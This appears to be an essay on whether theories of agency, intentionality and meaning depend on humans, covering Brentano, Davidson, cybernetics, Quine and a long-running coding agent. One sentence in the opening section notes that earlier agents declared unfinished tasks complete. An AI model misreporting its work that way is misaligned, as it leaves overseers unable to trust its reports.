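# Agency, meaning and intentionality when the human is no longer the standard of intelligence

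## What is being asked, and how a theory can depend on human beings

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved or changed. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about rain. Meaning is what a word or other sign has when it stands for something. Philosophers have developed theories of all three mostly by studying human beings, whom nearly everyone takes to act, think and speak. It is much less clear whether those theories hold for animals, machines, or possible descendants of humanity or its technology that think in ways people do not.

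*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) gives a concrete example of the problem. Derrick Choi gave Codex, OpenAI's software agent, an empty code repository and full access, and asked it to build a design tool. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model takes in and puts out) and generated about 30,000 lines of code.

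We would readily say that a person who worked as Codex did wanted to finish. One can hold that the same is true of Codex, because wanting to finish just is working in this way, or that Codex only behaved as if it wanted to. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the length of the task a system can carry through autonomously and coherently is a very good sign of how intelligent and general it is. He may well be right, but a measure of ability does not settle whether Codex wanted to finish.

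Failures raise the same difficulty. Osmani (2026) recalls in *Long-running Agents* that earlier agents would declare unfinished tasks complete. Such an agent may have had a false belief about its work, or it may only have produced the words that usually come at the end of a job.

### Aboutness

Both questions presuppose that something in the machine can be about the design tool, a property philosophers call intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of a thought about a piano, which picks out a piano, and the desire that a mosquito buzz off, which is directed at the mosquito. The term is unfortunate because it suggests intending to do something, which is only one of many states that have intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes, regrets and memories.

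The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. Brentano wanted psychology to be a science, so he needed a criterion to separate its subject matter from that of physics. He proposed that every mental phenomenon contains an object within itself, as when something is loved in love or affirmed or denied in judgement, and that no physical phenomenon does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes three theses in the passage: that mental states are directed towards things other than themselves, that these things have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states, and only mental states, have such directedness. If the third thesis is true, no one can consistently hold that Codex had a state about the design tool but has no mind.

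"Inexistence" means existence *in* the mental act, as Crane explains in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, though many readers have taken it to mean non-existence. In 1874 Brentano thought that every science, including physics, studies only appearances. He therefore took all objects of thought to be in the mind, and Pegasus posed no special problem until he dropped this view. In remarks published in 1911 he observed that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, whereas if someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". He doubted whether thinking of something was a relation to it and suggested calling it "quasi-relational", but this term does not explain how someone can think of what does not exist.

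It is puzzling how a thought can be directed at something, because the thing may not exist. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, yet a reader can love Anna Karenina. When Choi's run began there was no design tool, so if anything in the machine was directed at the tool, it was directed at something that did not exist. Thoughts can also be false. A belief that the program works is about the program even when the program is broken, and it is not obvious how a state can be tied to a situation that does not exist. A person can also believe something about an object under one name but not under another. Ava sees the planet Hesperus shining and believes that Hesperus shines, but she does not believe that Phosphorus shines, because she does not know that "Phosphorus" is another name for the same planet.

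For reasons like these, philosophers distinguish the object of a thought from its content, which Crane traces to Brentano's student Kasimir Twardowski. Content is what a thought, a sentence or an internal state expresses or represents. We can usually state it with a "that" clause, such as "that Hesperus is shining" or "that the program works". A thought can have content even when it has no object.

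Brentano's theory depends on human beings for its evidence, although his criterion does not mention them. His psychology drew its data from experience and introspection, so his examples of mental states were ones that a human being can find by looking inward.

### Believing and wanting

A mental state's content does not determine whether it is a belief or a desire. A programmer can believe that a program works and also want it to work, and the content is the same in both cases. The usual account of the difference starts from an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases do not match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they do not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires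 are like the list because the world is supposed to come to fit them. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

Put like that, the distinction is about where a mistake lies, and so about how things ought to go. Michael Smith later tried to restate it in terms of what beliefs and desires do. Sobel and Copp (2001) quote his formula in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when its owner has a perception with the content that not *p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure in the same circumstances, and disposes its owner to bring it about that *p*.

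The formula would suit a machine well, since it doesn't mention humans or even living things. A coding agent might keep a note that a certain test passes and delete the note when the test fails, so the note has the profile of a belief. The agent might also list passing the test as a goal and keep working until the test passes, so that list item has the profile of a desire.

But Sobel and Copp doubt that the formula defines belief. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because he takes the appearance to be an illusion. One could reply that only perceptions the driver accepts as evidence count. But accepting something as evidence already involves believing something about it, so the definition would rely on the notion it was meant to explain. Desires are also a problem for the formula, since a fair-weather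 fan wants her team to win but stops wanting it once the team starts to lose.

These cases defeat the formula as a definition. They are less damaging to it as a rough way of sorting states, and Smith himself offered it "very roughly". The more serious gap for machines is that the formula applies to states that already have the content *p*, and does not explain how a note in a computer's memory comes to be about a test, or about anything.

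### What makes an event an action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a standard conception of action from a standard theory of action. Anscombe and Donald Davidson established the conception, which takes intentional action as basic and explains action in general in terms of it. It also holds that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason.

One event can have many descriptions. In an example from Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one thing he did. It is an action because he did it intentionally under at least one of them, so alerting the prowler is something he did, although not intentionally. Similarly, spilling coffee is my action if I do it on purpose, or if I mean to empty my cup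 and wrongly think there is tea in it, but not if the coffee spills because you jiggle my hand.

Suppose a coding agent's repair to a menu breaks the function that exports files. If the agent repaired the menu intentionally, then breaking the export function was also its action, though an unintentional one. If nothing it did was intentional under any description, then on the standard conception it did not act at all. In that case, the twenty-five hours consisted only of events in some computers, and Choi was the only agent involved.

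The standard theory of what makes an event intentional under a description is Davidson's rather than Anscombe's. In a 1963 paper, he held that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views, economic prejudices and passing fancies. He called the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action, and argued that this reason also causes the action.

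Causal theories of action hold that a reason must cause the action because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a cream soda and believes he can get one there, so either desire would make sense of the visit. On Davidson's view, the haircut is Larry's reason for going because his desire for it, together with the accompanying belief, caused him to go. Some philosophers have looked for a different answer, for instance in what Larry would have done if the barber had been out of soda or unable to cut hair. Anscombe's approach, which became the main rival to causal theories, rests on the special knowledge that people have of what they are doing.

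But a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and knows that he need only loosen his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken. His belief and desire have caused the movement that gets him what he wanted, yet he did not let go intentionally. This is why the causal theory requires the mental states to cause the action "in the right way". Ferrero writes in *Intention* that Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is. Others have proposed that the desire must keep guiding the movement as it happens, or that the movement must be sensitive to changed conditions. The climber's was not, since his hands would have slackened in the same way on a stickier rope.

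Both proposals shift attention from what comes before an action to what happens during it. A day-long run by a software agent is therefore a better candidate for action than a single reply, because one can look for correction and guidance during the run. Long tasks also make it easier to see something the early theory left out, that people form intentions and keep to them. Ferrero describes how Davidson at first denied that intentions were distinct mental states but later accepted that they were.

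### Three things called a goal

"It had the goal of building a design tool" can mean at least three things. One is that people had that purpose for the machine, though Choi's own purpose was to stress-test how long the model could reliably follow instructions, and the design tool was a means to that. A purpose in this sense is a fact about the designer or the user, so even a hammer can have one. The nearest thing in nature is an evolved function. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is.

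It may mean instead that the machine's behaviour tends towards a certain end state. Okasha describes two marks that the philosopher Ernest Nagel used to identify such behaviour. The first is plasticity, which means that the system can reach the end state by different paths and from different starting points. The second is persistence, which means that internal adjustments bring the system back when something pushes it off course. A textbook case is the way the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is not supposed to count, and Nagel added a further condition to exclude it, though Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. An observer can test for both marks from outside by giving the agent a different starting point, or damaging its code halfway through, and seeing whether it still arrives at a working tool.

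Lastly, the sentence may mean that the machine contains a representation of the finished tool that guides what the machine does. We usually mean this when we say that a person has a goal, but it is too narrow to cover all of biology. Nagel pointed out that a tadpole's development into a frog is directed at an end, although nothing in the tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog.

Experiments can reveal the end state that a behaviour steers towards, but this may not be the benefit for which the behaviour evolved. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day, and experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Larry Wright, who introduced the example, took the function of the movement to be a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely the avoidance of predators. Similarly, a program that its makers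 meant to write good software might in fact steer towards passing tests.

The question of whether Codex wanted to finish is about a represented aim. The text the model worked from represented that aim, but in words Choi had put there. We still don't know whether anything in the machine had that content in its own right, and whether it guided what Codex did.

### The human being as model, source or judge

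A theory of agency, meaning or intentionality can depend on people in three ways. First, people can be its **model**, the standard example from which the theory takes its conditions. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to treat human intentional action as the paradigm, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of agency. Some philosophers now speak of "minimal agency", which requires no mental representations. The word "agent" did not originally refer to humans in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, its earliest recorded use in English, in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, was for a force capable of acting on matter.

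People can also be the **source** of meaning. On a widely held view, a written sentence is about something only because people use it to express their thoughts. Its intentionality is derived from the original intentionality of those thoughts. If the same holds for the symbols inside a computer, then any meaning Codex's notes had came from people.

A theory can also depend on people as the **judge**. Daniel Dennett held that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps predict what it will do. Someone has to make those predictions, and so far human beings have made them, with human habits of explanation. Okasha raises a related worry about whether goals in biology are objective facts about organisms or something people project onto them.

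We can test how much a theory depends on human beings by removing the role it gives them and seeing what remains of the theory. If human beings are the model, we replace them with a system that has a different body, history and way of thinking, and ask whether the theory's conditions can still be met, or even stated. If they are the source, we suppose that nobody ever meant anything by the system's symbols. If they are the judge, we suppose that no human is there to interpret the system, or that none could.

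The standard theory of action does rather well in the first of these trials. It requires states that make an action reasonable from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a being needs "the right functional organization", a phrase that does not restrict agency to human beings. But the theory takes beliefs and desires for granted. It does not explain what would make an internal state of Codex a belief that the work was unfinished, and a theory that does explain this may reintroduce people as source or as judge.

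## Purpose in machines, 1943 to 1953

Davidson explained action by beliefs and desires, so applying his theory to a machine requires first settling whether the machine has any. Twenty years earlier, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had defined purpose by how a thing behaves, without referring to beliefs or desires. They applied the same definition to torpedoes, cats and people.

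During the war, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one. The 1943 paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

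Rosenblueth and colleagues first distinguished two methods of studying a thing. Functional analysis examines its internal structure and organisation. The behaviouristic method ignores these and examines only how the surroundings affect the thing (its input) and how it affects them (its output). They defined purpose within the behaviouristic method. A cat consists largely of proteins and water, and a machine of metal and vacuum tubes, but under this method the difference is irrelevant if both change in the same way in relation to their surroundings.

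### Why a torpedo passes and a clock fails

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. This covers nearly everything, so the paper divides behaviour into kinds, first by the source of the energy. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone behaves passively because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird also behaves passively because the energy it controls stays outside it.

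"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. A torpedo's contact with a ship is one such condition.

The paper rejects the view, held by some people, that all machines are purposeful because somebody built each of them for something. Engineers design a roulette wheel to favour no result. A clock's maker had a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not head for any final condition. The hands reach twelve and go on. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but it works in the same way when someone fires it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because signals from the target ship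 alter its course. The paper calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful", and engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

Rosenblueth and colleagues next divided purposeful behaviour by whether feedback controls it. Broadly, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns to it as input, as in certain amplifiers. They used the word more narrowly, for cases in which the margin of error between a thing and its goal controls what the thing does. Such feedback is negative because it restrains output that would otherwise go past the goal. They reserved the old word "teleological", which means directed at an end, for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because it is over before any nerve impulse from the eye could correct it.

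The snake example is awkward for "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), which also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the frog triggers the snake's strike, whereas signals from a ship keep correcting the torpedo's course until it reaches the ship.

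### Feedback in numbers

The 1943 paper contains no equations, but a simple rule is enough to show how feedback works and how it fails. Let x(t) be a thing's position at step t, g the position of its goal and k the strength of its correction. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(g − x(t)).

The term in brackets is the margin of error. Suppose the goal is at 10 and the object starts at 0. With k = 0.5 it covers half the remaining distance at each step, so it moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and closes in on 10. With k = 2.5 the first correction moves it to 25. It is now 15 too far, so the next correction is −37.5, which takes it to −12.5, and the one after that takes it to 43.75. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks toward zero if k is between 0 and 2 and grows without limit if k is above 2, even though every correction is toward the goal.

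Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine of the second sort, which chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses altogether. They compared it with a patient who has a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The patient seems normal at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he moves it in swings that grow as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Wiener recalled, in a passage Nahas quotes, that the engineering came first and that when he asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot in this way, Rosenblueth at once named "purpose tremor".

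This is good evidence that human beings use feedback when they act on purpose. But the argument that the torpedo has a purpose depends on the converse, that whatever uses feedback has a purpose, and this is not evidence for that.

The rule also shows why prediction, the paper's last division, matters. If the goal moves away by one unit at each step and k is 0.5, the pursuer settles into trailing it by two units. An amoeba following a moving source trails it in the same way. A cat avoids the problem by running towards where the mouse is going to be, which the paper calls first-order prediction. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that human beings may differ from other mammals in the order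 of prediction they can reach. People therefore appear high on a scale that starts with amoebas and simple machines, but the conditions for having a purpose do not mention them.

### Who does the interpreting?

Human beings re-enter the theory through its definition of purpose. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which raises the question of who interprets it. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the phrase was vague, but defended the concept by appealing to our awareness of our own voluntary actions. They held that when we decide to drink from a glass, we select a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions, and that this is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation.

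A person's purpose may well be a fact, but it is a fact about what goes on inside the person, which the behaviouristic method was supposed to leave out. It is also hard to see how a purpose can be intrinsic to a machine if having one means being open to a certain interpretation. Signals from the ship steer the torpedo whether or not anyone is watching, which might suggest that the interpreter only detects a purpose that is already there. But the paper defines the error as the distance between the present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", so there is no error until someone has picked out a final state. Daniel Dennett later built a theory of belief and desire on this kind of interpretation, but the 1943 paper left this problem unresolved.

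The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized this account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The same issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Some of his objections were about wording. He noted that a perfectly still object "behaves" on their definition if other things move around it, and that they never defined "correlation". His counterexamples were more serious. If someone fixes a weight to a roulette wheel, or a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, the wheel or clock now reaches a final condition that stands in a definite relation to something else. As Nahas reports the argument, each would therefore suddenly have become intrinsically purposeful.

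Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo's run, for example, ends with contact, an explosion, a loud noise and fragments on the seabed, all of which are definite relations to other things. We call contact with the ship the goal partly because we know that navies buy torpedoes to sink ships.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their earlier paper. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. But they kept the principle that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", without speculation about the structure of the thing that acts.

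The clearest case for that principle is an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver. It makes very little difference to the man, who should expect the car to turn when he turns, whoever or whatever is steering. But a driver who only wanted to catch up with him and return his wallet would follow the same path for most of the way. Rosenblueth and Wiener could say that we need only watch for longer, and in this case they would be right, since the two drivers act differently at the end. It is less clear that longer observation always helps.

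Taylor tied purpose to belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. The 1943 definition was meant to avoid any appeal to belief and desire, so bringing them back raises the question of which machines have beliefs.

### Is feedback too cheap, and is it enough?

One can try to repair the definition by asking what would have happened in different circumstances. If the ship had turned, the torpedo would have turned too. If someone had moved the clock's hands an hour forward on New Year's Eve, the clock would have broken down showing one o'clock instead of midnight. This test rules out the clock but not the roulette wheel, which comes to rest with its weight at the bottom wherever it starts.

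It doesn't rule out a cup of coffee either. Hot coffee cools at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, so it follows the rule given above, with room temperature as g and a small k. If someone reheats it, it cools towards g again. It even counts as active, because it is the source of the heat it gives off. Yet nobody thinks coffee has the goal of reaching room temperature. The obvious difference is that a thermostat or a torpedo has one part that registers the error and another that uses a separate supply of energy to reduce it, and coffee has neither. That answer seems right, but we can give it only by looking inside, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had ruled out.

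Even with this added condition, very simple machines qualify as purposeful. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains feedback with the example of a flush toilet, in which a float falls with the water, opens a valve, and closes it again as the tank refills. The float registers the error and the water main supplies the energy. By this standard, the toilet has a goal. Saying so is harmless if it means only that the tank tends towards a certain level and recovers when someone disturbs it, which is useful to know, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the tank wants to be full.

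Failure is the hardest test of whether feedback is enough to give a machine a goal. We described the machine with k = 2.5, which moves from 0 to 25 to −12.5 to 43.75, as aiming at 10 and missing. A machine whose job was to get away from 10, by jumping to the other side and landing further off each time, would make the same moves. We could not tell from the movements alone which machine was failing and which was succeeding. When Rosenblueth and colleagues discussed their own overshooting machine, they said at the outset that its designer had meant it to hit the light.

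A related problem arises when the goal is absent. Nahas recounts a 1918 example from the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in which someone hunts for a pin when there is none. A nonexistent pin cannot send signals, so the search cannot depend on feedback from the goal. Perry concluded that finding a pin is only a hypothetical match for the search, like a nonexistent key that would fit a certain lock. Likewise, no signal from the finished design tool can have guided Codex's early steps.

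A generation before cybernetics, Perry discussed whether a thermostat could have a purpose. Its response restores the temperature, but he saw no sense in adding that the response occurs *in order to* restore it. He thought this required an animal that tries one thing after another and keeps what works, because only then has it selected an action as a means to something. The 1943 classification includes prediction but not learning, so it doesn't include this distinction.

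Philosophers continued to pursue the approach. Ernest Nagel's account, which identifies goal-directed systems by their plasticity and persistence, has its roots in cybernetics, as Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* points out. In a separate paper, Tugby argues that such theories need to refer to what a system would do in other circumstances, and that they are hard to state without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. He takes this as a reason to stop trying to reduce goal-directedness to anything else. A defender of Nagel could fairly reply that many useful concepts resist exact definition.

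### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, thought that no such repair could work. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he accused the cyberneticians of confusing "serving a purpose" with "carrying out" one, in Nahas's wording. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it, but that doesn't mean it has a purpose of its own, however closely it tracks its target.

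The distinction is sound, but it does not show that the torpedo has no purpose of its own. A couple may have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, and the child can serve that purpose while also having plans of her own. Jonas therefore had to give a reason for thinking that the torpedo differs from the child, and his reason was that living things have needs. A living thing must keep taking in matter and energy or it stops existing, so it has something at stake in what it does, whereas a machine exists whether or not it is running. He added that cybernetics accounted only for sensing and moving in animals and left out the emotion that connects them, such as the hunger that makes a cat chase a mouse it has seen.

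On this view humans are not the standard of purpose, since mice and worms have needs too. The requirement also excludes the toilet and the coffee, which need nothing. It is harder to apply to a robot that returns to its charger whenever its battery runs low. Jonas could say that the robot does not need the charge, because it still exists with a flat battery and someone can recharge it later, whereas nobody can revive a starved cat. But suppose we built the robot so that its circuits decayed beyond repair as soon as the power failed. Its existence would then depend on its activity, as the cat's does, yet few of us would conclude that it had begun to want electricity. If that is because it lacks hunger or a similar feeling, then Jonas's argument depends on feeling rather than on the threat of ceasing to exist. Later theories that ground goals in life try to explain need without relying on feeling.

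## Meaning fixed by interpreters and communities, 1960 to 1994

The cyberneticians called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, but they did not say by whom. From 1960 onwards, several philosophers put the interpreter at the centre of their theories of meaning and belief. They disagreed about what an interpreter has to be and whether interpretation only discovers what a speaker means or helps to determine it.

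### Quine's rabbit

W. V. O. Quine thought philosophers should study meaning as scientists study anything else, from evidence an outside observer could gather. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said herself.

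She then tests the guess, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes. Once she has worked out which words the speaker uses for yes and no, she points to another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker assents. She points to an owl and asks again, and the speaker dissents. A sentence's stimulus meaning, as Quine called it, consists of the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. If the same stimulations prompt assent to "Gavagai" from the speaker and to "Lo, a rabbit" from the translator, the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

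This does not show that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit. A second translator might suspect that these speakers recognise only parts of animals, and might translate the sentence as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Every assent and dissent would support his translation as much as hers. She could point to an ear and then to a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she would need to have translated the word for "same", and if her rival translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers will fit his translation too.

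Quine concluded that there is no further fact about the speaker's meaning for us to discover. He held that the physical facts fix all the facts there are, and that the only ones relevant to meaning are facts about how people are disposed to speak. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) discusses his example from a real language, Japanese. To count five oxen in Japanese, one adds a word called a classifier to the numeral and the noun. We can take the classifier to belong with the numeral, as a way of saying "five" for animals, and the noun to mean "ox". Or we can take the noun to mean "cattle" and the classifier to mean "head of". Both accounts translate the whole phrase correctly, and Quine held that between them "there is no question of right and wrong".

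Quine's translator does not give the speaker's words their meaning, because he had his dispositions before she arrived and will keep them when she leaves. Neither of them has to be human. But the method compares stimulations, such as patterns of light on the eye, and it is unclear what would count as a bat, or a program that takes in only text, receiving the same stimulation as a person. Quine came to doubt that we can make the comparison even between two people. By *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he relied instead on the translator's empathy, her ability to imagine what she would say in the speaker's place. The speaker's likeness to the translator then matters much more, because few people have any idea what they would say if they navigated by echo, as a bat does.

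### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson, who had studied with Quine, wanted a theory that would state what a speaker's sentences mean. A translation manual was not enough, because one can match sentences in two languages without understanding either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the theory as an empirical one that we might construct for speakers met "in the field or, simply, in line at the supermarket". Davidson took the theory's form from the logician Alfred Tarski. For every sentence of the language, it should yield a statement of when that sentence is true, such as "'Es regnet' is true if and only if it is raining".

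An interpreter has to find out what a speaker believes and what he means at the same time. When Kurt says "Es regnet", we can tell what he means if we know that he believes it is raining, and we can tell what he believes if we know what the sentence means, but at the start we know neither. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, proposed starting with the attitude of holding a sentence true, which an interpreter can detect without knowing what the speaker means by the sentence or what belief it expresses.

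Suppose the interpreter notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and not otherwise. She assumes that he is usually right about such things, so she takes the sentence to be true exactly when it is raining. This breaks the circle by "holding belief constant and then solving the meaning", as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas put it in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. She goes on to other sentences, works out what their shared words contribute, and revises her earlier guesses where they fit badly. She can then attribute some false beliefs to Kurt where she can explain them, for instance if it was dark.

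Her assumption that Kurt is mostly right is the principle of charity. Davidson later divided it into a principle of correspondence, which takes a speaker's beliefs to be largely true, and a principle of coherence, which takes the speaker to be largely rational. We use both without noticing. If a ketch sails past and your companion, who has good eyesight and a clear view, calls it a "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of two-masted boat for another, but he more probably uses the word differently from you.

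Davidson held that an interpreter has no choice about charity, because until she has matched most of a speaker's sentences with truths, she has not identified any belief of his that could be false. We can find that someone is wrong about rabbits only if enough of his beliefs are right for the mistaken one to be about rabbits.

However, these truths are what the interpreter believes to be true, and a human interpreter will expect a speaker to notice what people notice. David Lewis's 1974 reply to Davidson described the task more impersonally. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter may use only facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's has all the physical facts about a person, including those inside the head, and must "solve for the rest". Such a problem can have an answer even if nobody works it out. In Lewis's version,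 the interpreter is only a way of describing how physical facts fix beliefs and meanings, though the constraints that pick out the best solution still need a source.

### A language that we could not translate

Davidson argued in 1974 that we cannot make sense of the idea of beings whose concepts are so unlike ours that we could not translate anything they say. A quick argument for this is that anything showing their noises were speech would also show that we could interpret them. Davidson accepted the conclusion but thought this argument too quick, because it comes close to making translatability into English part of the definition of a language.

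Davidson therefore examined what people might mean by a different conceptual scheme. Some say that a scheme organises the world. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, so two schemes that organise the same world differently must have many objects in common, and we could translate what the others say about those. Others say that a scheme fits experience. A theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson denied that we understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. To pass Tarski's test, a theory of truth must state the truth condition of each sentence in our own words, which means translating the sentence.

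He thought that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly say that they are the same either, so he did not infer that all speakers share one scheme.

The appeal to Tarski is the weakest step. It shows that *we* would need a translation to state when an alien sentence is true, but not that the sentence can be true only if we can state this. Davidson considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He replied that if the Saturnians seemed to tell us they could translate Plutonian, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood them. That is a fair point about our evidence, but if the Saturnians do understand Plutonian, then it has interpreters who are not human.

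Thomas Nagel made a related objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which everyone's mind stops developing at the age of nine. A philosopher in that world could argue that nothing beyond their concepts makes sense, and would be wrong. We may be in the same position, a possibility that David Roden later explored for posthuman agents.

### Why a dog has no beliefs

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that only a creature with a language can believe anything. He started from Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so we can ask whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. These would be two different beliefs for a person,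 but Davidson thought the question hardly makes sense for the dog.

Even if we say the dog has a belief about that particular object, however we describe it, the dog must have some way of picking the object out. If it does so by thinking of it as a tree, it presumably needs other beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they burn, and we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has.

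Davidson admitted that these points suggest only that there cannot be much thought without language. To show that there can be none, he argued that a believer must have the concept of belief. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised, and being surprised involves realising that my belief was false. He thought nothing could have beliefs without being open to such surprises.

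Davidson then argued that the concept of belief depends on language, because it involves the difference between what someone believes and what is so. A man bolted to the ground can tell what direction an object is in, but he would need a second position to work out how far away it is. Similarly, Davidson suggested, a creature can have the idea of how things are objectively only if it and another creature respond to the same object and to each other. He called this triangulation. *Donald Davidson*, a teacher's summary of the essay, illustrates it with two monkeys. In poor light, one reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other has an example of a mistake because it has seen the lion.

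Neither half of the argument is secure. Donald Weiss described Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone. Arthur fails to hammer a piece of hot metal into shape, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and thoughts about those beliefs. This is a large concession, because Arthur looks surprised and has never communicated with anyone. Davidson also admitted that he did not know how to show that communication is the only way to acquire the idea of objective truth. Adina Roskies adds in *Davidson's Master Argument* that triangulation does not require an interpreter to have a rich concept of belief.

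Davidson expected people to accuse him of treating human beings as special. He answered that he was only describing our concepts, and that it is no surprise if human language is good at distinguishing human beings from other creatures. His condition does not require being human. Two machines that talked to each other about things they could both detect might meet it, but neither Arthur nor a simple machine would. Someone who knew no better might explain a heat-seeking missile's behaviour by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thought this explanation would be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile.

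### What a typed conversation leaves out

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. "Turing's Test", a 1990 essay in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), argues that no conversation of this kind can show that a machine thinks, even though a machine that answers questions in fluent English might seem to have the language that the dog lacks.

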